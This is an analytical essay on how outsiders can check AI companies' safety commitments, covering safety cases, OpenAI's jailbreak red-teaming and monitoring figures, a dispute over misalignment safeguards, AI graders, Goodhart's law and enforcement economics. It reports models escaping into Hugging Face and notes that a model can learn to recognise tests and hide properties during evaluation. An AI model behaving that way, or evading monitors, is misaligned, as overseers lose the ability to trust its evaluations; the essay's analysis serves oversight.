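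Anthropic is right about the incentive, but the new policy only partly removes it. The company has less reason to deny that a model is dangerous, because admitting it no longer implies a pause. But it still wants to release its models, and that pressure could affect whether it judges an argument strong enough. Outsiders would find that influence harder to detect than a missing protection, but they have more of Anthropic's reasoning to examine, and METR has already used a Risk Report to disagree with the company in public. As an additional safeguard, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report if the company justifies going ahead partly by how little its model adds to the existing danger.

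### Making a judgment reviewable

An expert's decision is easier to review if the company does five things:

- writes down its reasons before the release, when nobody knows how it will turn out;
- states the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, as Measure 7.2 of the Code requires;
- sets out the argument as a safety case, which connects each claim to its evidence;
- lets independent reviewers examine the argument;
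- records who disagreed and why.

Safety cases for advanced AI usually rely on one of three arguments: that the model can't do the dangerous thing (inability), that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model could do it (control), or that the model is unlikely to try (alignment).

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) includes a short control argument. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026 with safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. It accepted that people might find universal jailbreaks but considered the risk "sufficiently minimized" for three main reasons. The conditions in the last column of the table below are illustrations and not OpenAI's.

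| OpenAI's reason | Evidence in the system card | Condition that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks are hard to find | Red-teamers found six in 1,375 hours; the UK's AISI developed one in about ten | Skilled outsiders find one in under 40 hours |
| Monitoring will catch people who use one | On difficult examples, the monitor caught 88.8% of the responses it should have flagged, but only 24.1% of its flags were right | More than one in ten serious offenders keeps access for over a week |
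| OpenAI can find and fix jailbreaks that become public | It has a bug bounty and a process for quick repairs | A public jailbreak keeps working for more than three days |

The red-teamers needed about 229 hours per jailbreak, which supports OpenAI's first reason. AISI's ten hours are evidence against it, and would have met the first condition before the release. OpenAI also noticed that its more skilled red-teamers succeeded faster, so the average is a poor guide to how quickly the attackers who matter most would succeed.

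AISI's jailbreak was easier to find than to use. It worked on about 78% of the test requests, but only when AISI allowed up to 200 tries at each. Monitoring has many chances to detect an attacker who needs that many tries, so the argument depends heavily on how well the monitoring works.

OpenAI chose difficult examples and deliberately set the monitor to flag too much, and about three in four of its flags on responses were false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that false alarms can delay the detection of real attackers. A reviewer should ask how quickly staff work through the flags and how many offenders they suspend. Fixing jailbreaks quickly doesn't make up for such delays, because OpenAI can't fix a jailbreak that an attacker keeps secret.

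Once OpenAI had agreed to conditions like these, other people could check some of them without an expert. For example, they could check the three-day limit by comparing two dates. But an expert would still have to justify choosing three days instead of ten.

Even if all three reasons held, someone would have to decide whether the remaining risk was worth taking. OpenAI wanted people who defend computer systems to have easy access to the model's abilities. Two experts could accept every figure in the system card and still disagree about how much risk that benefit justifies.

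A record of dissent helps reviewers assess commitments that depend on expert judgment. Under OpenAI's framework, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and its leaders can approve or reject them. The record should include the group's advice, any members who disagreed, and the leaders' reasons for any rejection. If nobody objects in two years of difficult decisions, a reviewer should ask staff whether they feel able to object.

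In November 2026, OpenAI announced a pilot in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that lets Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine its work from inside the company. The pilot has protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. Reviewers like these should see the evidence and write a provisional verdict before they read the company's conclusion, because people easily find reasons for an answer they have already been given.

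### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The same model caused a dispute about what OpenAI had promised. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity, a level at which the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment, in case the model deceives its developers or works against them. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and had therefore broken California law, which requires companies to follow their own frameworks.

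OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to take a long series of actions without human direction. It said the model hadn't shown this ability in tests and that internal experts agreed. It admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but was confident it had complied with the law. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

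Both sides can find support in the text. The framework has a table that lists dangers in one column and safeguards in another. The phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appears only in the dangers column, where it describes how a model might get around OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and doesn't mention autonomy, which favours the critics.

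But the safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each safeguard belongs to a particular danger. In that row, only the danger that mentions autonomy involves a misbehaving model. A separate table requires a report on misalignment safeguards when a model has both long-range autonomy and a High capability in any category. OpenAI could argue that this makes autonomy the trigger. The critics could reply that the second table would still be useful under their reading, because it also covers models that are High only in biology.

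The critics' reading is more natural, since anyone who wanted to know what a High cybersecurity model needs would look in the safeguards column. Under that reading, little is left to judge. OpenAI wrote in the system card that its monitoring of internal use, which was not designed to stop harm as it happened, would not be adequate for a safeguards report on those risks.

Under OpenAI's reading, whether the safeguards were required depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, but for autonomy it relied on a lack of evidence that the model had the ability. If it had applied the cybersecurity standard to both, it might have had to add the safeguards even under its own reading.

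OpenAI said it would make its meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …*). Johnston also thought the models had reached the "Critical" threshold, but noted that another phrase could be disputed. One route to that threshold requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it wasn't clear that the flaws in this attack qualified.

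By contrast, anyone can open OpenAI's system cards to check the Midas Project's September allegation that the company had not published the risk tiers described in its Frontier Governance Framework. That framework has tiers from one to three in four categories, and Forlini reported that the system cards for three releases since May contained none. Checking whether OpenAI assigned tiers privately would require its internal records.

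### Disclosing choices as choices

Companies often present a choice of values as if it were part of a technical method. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, November 2026) proposes that the next revision of the Code require companies to identify these choices.

One example is how OpenAI scored refusals when it tested GPT-6 Astra for dangerous abilities. It counted each refusal as a success, assuming the model could have answered. It had used the same rule for GPT-5.3-Codex.

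How testers count refusals can change whether a model reaches a threshold. On one biology test, an earlier OpenAI model refused or only partly answered 30% of the questions. Suppose a similar model answers 50% correctly and gets the other 20% wrong. Its score is 80% if refusals count as successes, 50% if they count as failures, and about 71% if testers leave them out (50 ÷ 70). If the threshold is 75%, the model reaches it only when refusals count as successes, which is OpenAI's rule. That rule is cautious and easy to defend, but it rests on the view that missing a dangerous ability is worse than overstating one.

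Martino Lena also cites OpenAI's decision to release Astra even though the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and Anthropic's decision not to give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before release. Under the proposal, the AI Office would keep a public list of the stages in a model's life cycle that require such choices. Each company would record what it decided at each stage and the principles behind the decision. The AI Office could compare companies and question the ones that stood out, but it wouldn't prescribe what they decide.

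An entry for the refusals might look like this:

- **Choice:** count refusals as successes.
- **Alternatives:** count them as failures, or leave them out.
- **Reason:** missing a dangerous ability is worse than overstating one.
- **Effect:** the score rises from 50% to 80%.

A checker could confirm mechanically that the company had completed every entry, but an expert would still have to judge whether the reasons were good. Companies could fill the form with standard phrases. Asking them how the alternatives would change the result makes that harder, because they have to rerun the calculation.

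Many decisions also involve both value judgments and unsettled scientific questions. For example, OpenAI relied on Astra's alignment as the main safeguard when monitoring became less reliable. Astra's alignment is partly an empirical matter, so OpenAI shouldn't be able to avoid questions about the evidence by calling the decision a value judgment. A good entry would separate what the company believed from how much risk it was willing to take if that belief was wrong.

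### How far graders agree

Several groups have tried to make judgments about safety frameworks more systematic by grading them. Alaga and colleagues proposed an early rubric in 2024, with seven criteria, 21 more specific indicators and grades from A to F. They suggested three ways to apply it:

- a survey of outside experts;
- a Delphi study, in which experts grade separately, discuss their reasons and then grade again;
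- an audit with access to confidential information and staff.

"A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks" warns that many of its criteria are hard to measure objectively and that scores might be inconsistent. In a Delphi study, it is worth keeping the first grades as well as the final ones, because if the experts start far apart and agree after discussion, a reader can then check whether they found better reasons or followed the most confident expert.

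*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* is more detailed, with 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. Anthropic's score is for the policy it had before February 2026, so it doesn't show whether the new policy is better or worse.

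The study also gives some idea of which problems companies could fix now. For governance, such as who makes decisions and who audits them, the median score was 20%, but a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 75%. For analysing and evaluating risk, the same company would score only 39%. The researchers suggest that governance can borrow from other industries, while risk analysis may need methods that nobody has developed yet.

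This study gives little indication of how far independent graders would agree. One researcher first scored three of the four parts, and another scored the fourth, governance. Two more then reviewed everything, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. This probably removed some mistakes, but no two people graded the same criterion separately from the start, so we can't calculate an agreement rate. The team published its reasons and supporting quotations for all 780 scores, so outsiders can challenge individual ones.

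Small differences between companies' scores mean little. The scale jumps from 25% for "partially addressed" to 50% for "moderately addressed". If another grader chose the higher step for a quarter of the criteria, and all criteria had equal weight, a company's total would rise by about six points. Six of the twelve companies scored between 16% and 21%, so their order could easily change. SaferAI, which carried out the study, disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

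The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' safety practices more broadly, in six domains. An expert panel graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that none got better than a C+. Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received an F.

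The two studies agree on which companies come first and second but are less consistent further down. The framework study gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas an earlier edition of the index rated Google DeepMind higher. Another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The main reason is that the framework study gave credit only for what companies had promised in their frameworks, while the others also considered things like safety research. A checker should make sure that the experts were answering the same question before treating a difference between grades as a disagreement.

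### AI models as judges

An AI model can read a long Model Report in minutes and apply the same instructions to every company. With fixed settings, it may also give the same answer each time. Its output can therefore look like the result of a mechanical check without being right. Similarly, everyone can agree on how many times a report uses the word "risk" without knowing whether the report is candid.

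Running the model again, as Zhu did when coding changes of wording, tests only whether its answers are consistent. To test whether they are correct, someone has to compare them with experts' decisions on the same cases. OpenAI did this with the monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex and found that most of the flags on difficult responses were wrong. Rerunning the monitor might not have revealed these mistakes, because it could have repeated them every time.

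Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three models each give the wrong answer in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong in about 2.8% of cases (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If they all fail on the same cases, the majority will be wrong in 10%, and their unanimous answers will look more reliable than they are. Shared errors are most likely among models from one company, but models from different companies can also have them if they learned from the same texts.

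A further problem arises when a company uses its own model to grade its safeguards. OpenAI used GPT-5.2-thinking to grade the 21 universal jailbreaks that red-teamers submitted in the tests described above. The model rated six as complete and 14 as partial. If it had wrongly rated a complete jailbreak as partial, OpenAI's safeguards would have looked stronger than they were. GPT-5.2-thinking may also have graded some attacks on itself, since it was one of the models OpenAI gave the red-teamers. In a separate campaign, OpenAI counted a finding only if two human experts agreed on it.

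There is no evidence that GPT-5.2-thinking favoured OpenAI, but a checker could test for such bias by giving a model the same evidence twice, once with its maker's name and once with a rival's, and seeing whether the verdict changes. Experts could also regrade a random sample of submissions without seeing the model's grades, though with only 21 submissions they could have regraded all of them.

These tests work best when there is a right answer to compare with. An AI model might become better than any human expert at estimating how likely an attack is to succeed. But if experts disagree because some care more about helping cyber defenders and others care more about preventing attacks, an AI judge trained on the majority view will repeat the majority's preference. Whoever selects the experts has a large influence on what that preference is, and the company should disclose who the experts were.

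## How easy measures replace the commitments they stand for

Checkers use proxies that are easy to measure, such as a benchmark score, a dated document or an AI judge's grade, in place of what a commitment is about. Nobody could check a safety framework without them, but they become a problem when people care about the proxy and stop asking about the commitment. The checker, the company, the drafter or the reader can each cause this, often unintentionally.

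### Four ways it happens

A checker may examine only what is easy to examine. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* includes the criterion "The company has an executive risk officer with sufficient resources" and assesses it by looking for such a role in the text of the framework. That is a fair way to score a document, but someone checking a company's promise to have a risk officer also needs to see the officer's budget and talk to the officer's staff.

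Tests can be too narrow in the same way. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, evaluations of biological risk have mostly covered standard public releases. Trusted access programmes, which give selected users access the public doesn't have, get less consistent attention, even though they may materially change the risk.

A company may aim to score well on the measure rather than to meet the commitment behind it. Anthropic promises classifier guards at least as robust as its first ones, and it has tested three generations of them with the same eight biology questions. If engineers at any company adjusted a filter until it handled eight known questions perfectly, the filter's score would rise even if it got no better at blocking other questions.

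Drafters might write only commitments that can be measured. A promise to look for unknown dangers is hard to check, so the second draft of the Code included a target of spending a tenth of research hours on exploratory safety research. A company could have spent all those hours on work that had little chance of finding anything. The drafters later dropped this indicator, along with others.

Once easy measures count as evidence under one law, the drafters of the next are likely to accept them too. Seth and Sankarapu describe three pressures that favour such measures: companies want to release models quickly, countries compete with each other, and simple tests are practical. In California, a vetoed bill would have required third parties to determine whether models were safe, but its replacement, Senate Bill 53, relies on disclosure and incident reports. Seth and Sankarapu consider it reasonable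 to expect one law to influence the next in this way, but they do not treat that influence as a proven cause, and in California industry also wanted flexibility.

A reader may mistake a passed check for achieving the goal behind it. OpenAI promises to run a suite of evaluations before deployment, and running them keeps the promise whatever the results. A customer who reads "tested before release" could easily take it to mean "safe".

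Seth and Sankarapu give a legal example. The AI Act requires that people overseeing certain AI systems can "correctly interpret" the output, but it doesn't define how accurate their interpretation must be. A company could give them saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to have influenced the result. Doing so would meet a permissive reading of the rule without showing that anyone understands the system. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if independent checkers can't reproduce the check or if the evidence can't support the conclusion. A fragile claim may still be true, but readers often trust it more than they should.

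### Goodhart's law and Volkswagen's diesel cars

The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. He was writing about monetary policy, but people now apply Goodhart's law to any measure that becomes a target.

Suppose a regulator notices that companies whose staff report more safety concerns have fewer accidents, and starts to reward companies for the number of reports. Managers then tell every team to file two a month. The number of reports used to distinguish careful companies from careless ones because nobody was trying to raise it, but now it mostly reflects which managers set a quota.

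Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-documented example of a product designed to perform well on a test. The US limit on nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, was 0.07 grams per mile. Regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, with the car on rollers and a fixed driving pattern. Volkswagen installed software that recognised the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and much less on the road.

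In a 2014 study, researchers at West Virginia University measured the emissions of three diesel cars as they drove on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled its cars, but California's regulator tested them after the recall and found their emissions still too high.

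Volkswagen admitted what the software did in September 2015, after regulators had refused to approve its 2016 diesel models. That month the US Environmental Protection Agency issued a notice covering about 482,000 cars, which it said emitted up to 40 times the limit on the road. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties. That year the EU began to require road tests as well as laboratory tests for new car models.

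Laboratory tests of Volkswagen's cars could not distinguish a car with low emissions from one whose emissions were low only in the laboratory. Seth and Sankarapu make the same point about a model that hides a property during an evaluation. Volkswagen's engineers built their software to recognise the test, but a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

### Why a stronger reward can lower safety

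An easy measure can do damage even if nobody cheats. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained why with a mathematical model of a worker who has several tasks. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing.

In the simplest version, an employer wants two tasks done but can measure only one. Even without a bonus, the worker does some of both, because people take some satisfaction in their work. The employer then offers a bonus for the measured task. If the two tasks compete for time and attention, the worker moves some effort from the unmeasured task to the measured one.

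For a worker who doesn't mind risk, the best bonus per hour of measured work is:

best bonus = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ is the value to the employer of one more hour on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. The C terms describe how the worker's cost of effort rises. The ratio of the C terms is the number of hours the unmeasured task loses for each hour the bonus adds to the measured one. If the worker dislikes risk and the measurement is noisy, a positive bonus should be smaller still.

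Suppose a safety researcher spends 20 hours a week on documents that a checker will count and 20 hours looking for dangers that nobody has listed. Each hour on documents adds one point of safety, and each hour of searching adds three. For every extra hour that a bonus leads the researcher to spend on documents, they spend 0.8 fewer hours searching.

| Bonus for documents | Hours on documents | Hours searching | Total safety |
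|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 20 + 60 = 80 |
| Moderate | 30 | 12 | 30 + 36 = 66 |
| Strong | 40 | 4 | 40 + 12 = 52 |

With the strong bonus, the researcher works four hours longer and spends twice as much time on documents, but total safety falls by 35%. The formula gives 1 − 3 × 0.8 = −1.4, so any positive bonus reduces total safety. The figures are invented, but a bonus has this effect whenever the searching it displaces is worth more than the documents it adds.

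Holmstrom and Milgrom also studied jobs that are worthless if the worker neglects the unmeasured part. They proved that the best contract for these jobs, within their model, pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. They cite fast-food chains as evidence that fits the model. Franchise owners keep at least 90% of their sales, while managers of restaurants the chain owns typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. One explanation is that a manager with a large bonus might neglect the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure and belongs to the chain.

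A company that answers to a regulator has limited staff, just as an employee has limited time. If the AI Office acted on every late Model Report but never on a poor one, a sensible company would move people from analysing risks to meeting deadlines.

### Measure 8.1 and the organisation chart

Measure 8.1 of the Code requires companies to define clearly who is responsible for managing systemic risk. The Code presumes that a company has done this if it assigns four roles in a specified way, "as appropriate" for its risks. Each role addresses a real gap in risk management, but a company could fill all four in name only.

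| Role | What a check of the role catches | How a company could satisfy it on paper | What else to look at |
|---|---|---|---|
| A board committee or other independent body oversees risk management | Nobody above the executives is watching | The committee meets once a year and approves everything | Minutes that show questions, refusals or delays |
| Executives in charge of research or products own the risks | The people who create the risk aren't responsible for it | They pass the work to managers who can't delay a launch | Whether such a manager has ever delayed one |
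| An executive with no responsibility for research or products monitors the risks | People are monitoring their own work | The executive has no staff, or a bonus that depends on release dates | Budget, access to data and terms of pay |
| An audit head or similar person gives assurance that the measures are adequate | Nobody checks the whole system | The auditors confirm only that documents exist | What the auditors criticised and what changed afterwards |

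In October 2026, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* added a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. It focuses on this Measure on the grounds that clarification is most needed there. For Measures 8.2 and 8.3, on resources and risk culture, it gives priorities for implementation. A checker short of time might therefore check only Measure 8.1, the one with a checklist.

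Checking roles is still worthwhile because some companies haven't described even the basics. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) found no oversight body in one company's framework. In another case, a leadership team would decide whether to release a model, but it was unclear who would be on it.

Measure 8.1 is about defining responsibilities, so most of the paper solutions in the table might not breach it. A risk executive with no staff is better evidence of a breach of Measure 8.2. The four roles are therefore a good proxy for Measure 8.1 but a poor one for Commitment 8 as a whole. Framework templates are limited in the same way. METR (2025) published framework text matched to the Code, with headings for resources and risk culture. This could save a company time, but the company could fill in every heading and still give its risk executive no staff.

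The Commission's report interprets the Measures by their purpose as well as their wording. It also considers *effet utile*, the principle that EU law should have practical effect. Under this approach, a company would struggle to defend a committee that exists only on paper.

### Staff surveys as evidence of risk culture

The Code's example indicators of a healthy risk culture include anonymous surveys that "find that staff are comfortable raising concerns" about systemic risks, know the channels for doing so and understand the framework. A company can most easily improve knowledge of the channels, by sending everyone a reminder the week before the survey. Making frightened staff comfortable takes much longer, so a checker should ask for each question's result separately.

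A survey can detect widespread fear of raising concerns, and repeated surveys can show whether it is getting worse. But a good company-wide average can hide a serious problem in one team. Suppose 90% of a company's 1,000 employees are comfortable raising concerns, but 30 of the other 100 work in the 40-person team that tests models for dangerous abilities. Then only a quarter of that team is comfortable raising concerns, even though its members are the most likely to have something to report.

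The result also leaves out people who don't answer. If 600 of the 1,000 employees respond and 95% of them (570 people) are comfortable, the share among all employees could be anywhere from 57% to 97%, depending on what the other 400 think. Staff who fear their managers may be less likely to respond, especially in a team so small that they doubt the survey is anonymous.

A company can also get a better survey result by asking leading questions, or by giving managers a bonus for high scores so that they press their teams for good answers. A survey is most useful if nobody's pay depends on the result. The checker should read the questions, find out when the company sent them, and compare the answers with what happened to people who raised concerns.

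### When a crude rule is better than a judge

Easy measures can mislead, but leaving more decisions to experts also has risks. Experts can be biased or captured, meaning that they come to serve the interests of the companies they review. Martino Lena notes that providers still partly define safety and compliance by their own criteria. Many of the people who could challenge those criteria also hope to work for the companies or sell them services. Disclosing commercial interests helps. Gekker and colleagues gave their peer reviewers a full statement of the authors' commercial interests and asked them to look for recommendations they might have influenced.

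A crude rule has the advantage that outsiders can see when someone breaks it, whereas a captured expert's decision may look just like an honest one. Suppose that 20 of 100 planned releases are unsafe, and that releasing an unsafe model does five times as much harm as wrongly blocking a safe one. These figures are invented.

| Who or what decides | Unsafe models released | Safe models blocked | Total harm |
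|---|---|---|---|
| Honest expert | 2 | 5 | 2 × 5 + 5 = 15 |
| Fixed rule | 6 | 15 | 6 × 5 + 15 = 45 |
| Captured expert | 16 | 0 | 16 × 5 + 0 = 80 |

The honest expert does best, but the rule does much better than the captured expert. The rule is the safer choice on average if the expert has more than about a 46% chance of being captured.

Rules sometimes beat honest experts too. In 2000, the psychologist William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies that compared experts' predictions about human health and behaviour with those of a formula. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. But researchers could base such formulas on many past cases with known outcomes. Nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes, so an expert would still have to choose where to set the rule.

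Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument for a fixed wage also depends on workers doing some useful work without a bonus. If a company does safety work only when forced to, it won't use the time saved on documents to search for hidden dangers. A crude rule at least guarantees that such a company does the work the rule measures.

### When a proxy is safe to use

A checker can put more weight on a proxy if it meets these conditions:

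- **The easiest way to pass is to do the real work.** If a checker hides a decoy copy of model weights, staff have to search the company's storage properly to find it.
- **The measured work helps the unmeasured work.** In the example of the safety researcher, suppose each extra hour on documents made searching easier and led to another half-hour of it. The best bonus would then be 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. A good incident log might have this effect, because investigators can look for patterns in it.
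- **The company can't choose what the checker sees.** Someone else draws the samples, or the company doesn't know in advance which ones the checker will want.
- **The claim is narrow.** Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural tests often adequate for specific limits on ability, demographic bias and defined kinds of robustness. Their most positive example is Singapore's AI Verify, which turns principles into specific tests and questionnaires, though even that can't show that a model has no hidden objectives.
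- **Someone keeps comparing the proxy with results.** If the score improves for two years and incidents don't fall, the checker should find out why before relying on the score again.

### Signs of substitution and what to do about them

None of the signs below proves that a measure has replaced its commitment, because each can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to check |
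|---|---|---|
| Safeguard scores rise, but outsiders still break in as often | The attackers have improved too | Try new attacks on both the old and new safeguards |
| Many results fall just above the pass mark | Teams stop working on a problem once they pass | How many times the company ran the test, and what it changed between runs |
| Every company passes | Practice has improved across the industry | Whether a harder test separates them |
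| Internal reviews never change a decision | The proposals were good | Whether staff withdrew any proposals before the review |
| Results are worse when nobody expects a check | The checker happened to choose a bad day | More days, chosen at random |

Unannounced checks are harder to prepare for. Suppose a company leaves a filter off on one day in five. If the company knows when the checker is coming, it can switch the filter on for those days. If the checker instead tests the filter on ten random, unannounced days, the chance of finding it off at least once is about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

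Changing the tests makes them harder to train for, but it also makes results harder to compare from year to year. A tester can keep some questions the same for comparison, hold others back and replace any that leak. The Code also allows for tests going out of date, since a major improvement in evaluation methods can oblige a company to update its Model Report under Measure 7.6.

Outcome checks compare the measure with what happens in the world, as the road tests did for Volkswagen. Measure 9.1 requires signatories to look for serious incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. A checker can search the same sources and see what a signatory missed. Catastrophes are rare, so a year without one is weak evidence of safety, and near misses usually provide more information.

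Writing the purpose beside the measure also helps. The *Code of Practice* (2025) does this for safety frameworks, stating that their purpose is to outline how companies ensure that systemic risks are acceptable. A checklist could do the same for every item, for example by adding "so that directors can stop a dangerous release" after "the risk committee met four times". A checker who finds four sets of minutes but no discussion of any release then has a clear reason to object. The checker knows what to ask, although deciding whether a company has served the purpose may take an expert.

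Holmstrom and Milgrom propose dividing the work so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* gives the example of paying one teacher a bonus for mathematics scores and another a fixed salary. An AI company could reward one team for complete and punctual documents and pay a separate team a fixed salary to look for dangers that nobody has listed. A checker should make sure the company doesn't move people from the second team to the first whenever the first has a deadline.

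## Designing enforcement for each kind of commitment

A regulator can enforce a deadline almost automatically, but enforcing a word like "appropriate" takes judgment. Legal scholars have studied this difference for decades in fields such as road safety, pollution and food. Their work helps show which AI commitments should become exact rules, which should stay broad, and when companies should write their own plans.

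### Rules, standards and company plans

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from standards by when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers work out what a rule requires before anyone acts, for example by setting a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, while a court works out what a standard requires afterwards, for example by deciding whether a driver broke a ban on "excessive" speed. Rules take more work to write, but standards take more work to apply, because drivers have to predict what a court would accept and the court has to decide each case.

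Whether an exact test or a broad requirement is cheaper depends largely on how often the regulator applies it. Suppose an exact security test would cost a regulator €2 million to write and €10,000 to apply each time, while a broad requirement of "adequate security" would cost €200,000 to write and €100,000 to apply. The exact test would cost €1.8 million more at the start but save €90,000 per use, so it would recover the extra cost after 20 uses. If the regulator reviewed ten companies twice a year, that would take one year. But if attackers' methods changed so fast that the regulator had to rewrite the test every six months, each version would be used only ten times and would not recover its extra cost.

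For AI, Kaplow's argument is a reason to use rules for things that happen often and in much the same way, such as sending in reports, and standards for rare or unfamiliar events, such as a model finding a new way out of its test environment. It is also a reason for regulators to publish their decisions. Once a regulator has explained why one company's safety margin was too small, other companies have something close to a rule to follow.

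*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) studied laws that require a company to analyse its own risks, write a plan and follow it. Food regulators use this approach when they require a processor to find and control the points in its plant where contamination could occur. The paper concluded that the approach suits industries where companies differ a lot and a regulator can't easily measure the results.

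Frontier AI meets both conditions. Nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe the way an inspector measures smoke from a chimney, and companies know far more about their models than regulators do. The Code largely follows this approach, since signatories write their own frameworks, set their own risk tiers and justify their own decisions.

The approach works best when a company would itself suffer from the harm, as a food company does if it poisons its customers. An AI company gets the revenue from a risky release, but other people would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe. The company therefore has less reason to plan well, and a regulator has to check both the plan's quality and whether staff follow it.

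### Tools for records, tests and judgments

For record checks, software can compare a date with a deadline and notify the company the same day. The penalty can be small and fixed in advance, rising with each extra day, as long as the company can correct errors in the record.

The regulator's records have to be reliable too. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which governs evaluations and fines under the AI Act, counts an electronic document as received on the day the Commission sends an acknowledgement. If an official took three days to send one, a company that filed on time could appear late. Sending acknowledgements automatically on receipt would solve this.

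For evaluations, the regulator needs access to the model and the ability to repeat the company's tests. If a repeat gives a worse result, the regulator should usually run the test a third time before doing anything else, because fair tests of the same model can give different results. If the result is still poor, the regulator can make the company improve its safeguards or limit the release until the model passes. Fines make more sense for companies that refuse access or misreport results.

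When a commitment requires judgment, the company should have to give its reasons before it acts, ideally in a safety case, and a panel of independent experts should assess them. Having several panel members and publishing dissents reduces the influence of one biased expert. Since honest experts disagree, the regulator should usually respond to a weak argument by ordering the company to strengthen it or delay the release. It can reserve fines for companies that give no reasons or give reasons they know to be false. The company also needs a right of appeal to a body that reviews whether the panel considered the evidence and reached a reasonable conclusion.

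### Why a rarely detected breach is hard to deter

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic arithmetic of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A company that thinks only about money will break a commitment if it gains more than the fine it expects:

expected fine = chance of detection × fine

To deter the breach, the fine has to exceed the gain divided by the chance of detection. The table applies this to an imaginary company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion a year, using invented gains and chances of detection.

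| Breach | Gain to the company | Chance of detection | Fine must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| It sends a Model Report late | €1 million | 95% | €1.05 million |
| It tests a model on too small a budget | €20 million | 20% | €100 million |
| It leaves a known danger out of its risk analysis | €100 million | 5% | €2 billion |

The maximum fine under the AI Act is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For this company that is €600 million, which is more than enough to deter the first two breaches but far too little to deter the hidden danger. To deter the hidden danger, the regulator would have to raise the chance of detection to about 17% (100 ÷ 600), for example by protecting whistleblowers, interviewing staff or reading internal logs.

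A longer time limit for imposing fines also raises the expected fine. The European Commission can fine a company up to five years after a breach ends, and each step in its investigation, such as a request for information, restarts the five years, normally up to a total of ten. If the 5% in the table is the chance of a fine in a single year and the evidence survives, the chance over five years is about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵), and the expected fine rises from €30 million to about €136 million, which is more than the company gained.

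Larger fines work less well for commitments that need judgment, because experts will sometimes condemn good work. Suppose a panel condemns 60% of poor risk analyses and 20% of good ones, and the fine is €50 million. A good analysis lowers the expected fine from €30 million to €10 million, so the incentive to do one is worth €20 million. Doubling the fine would double the incentive, but it would also double what a careful company expects to lose. A more accurate panel would increase the incentive while reducing that loss. If it condemned 80% of poor analyses and 5% of good ones, the original fine would give an incentive of €37.5 million and cost a careful company €2.5 million on average.

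### What the AI Act allows

The AI Office has been able to use the following powers on the Commission's behalf since 2 August 2026:

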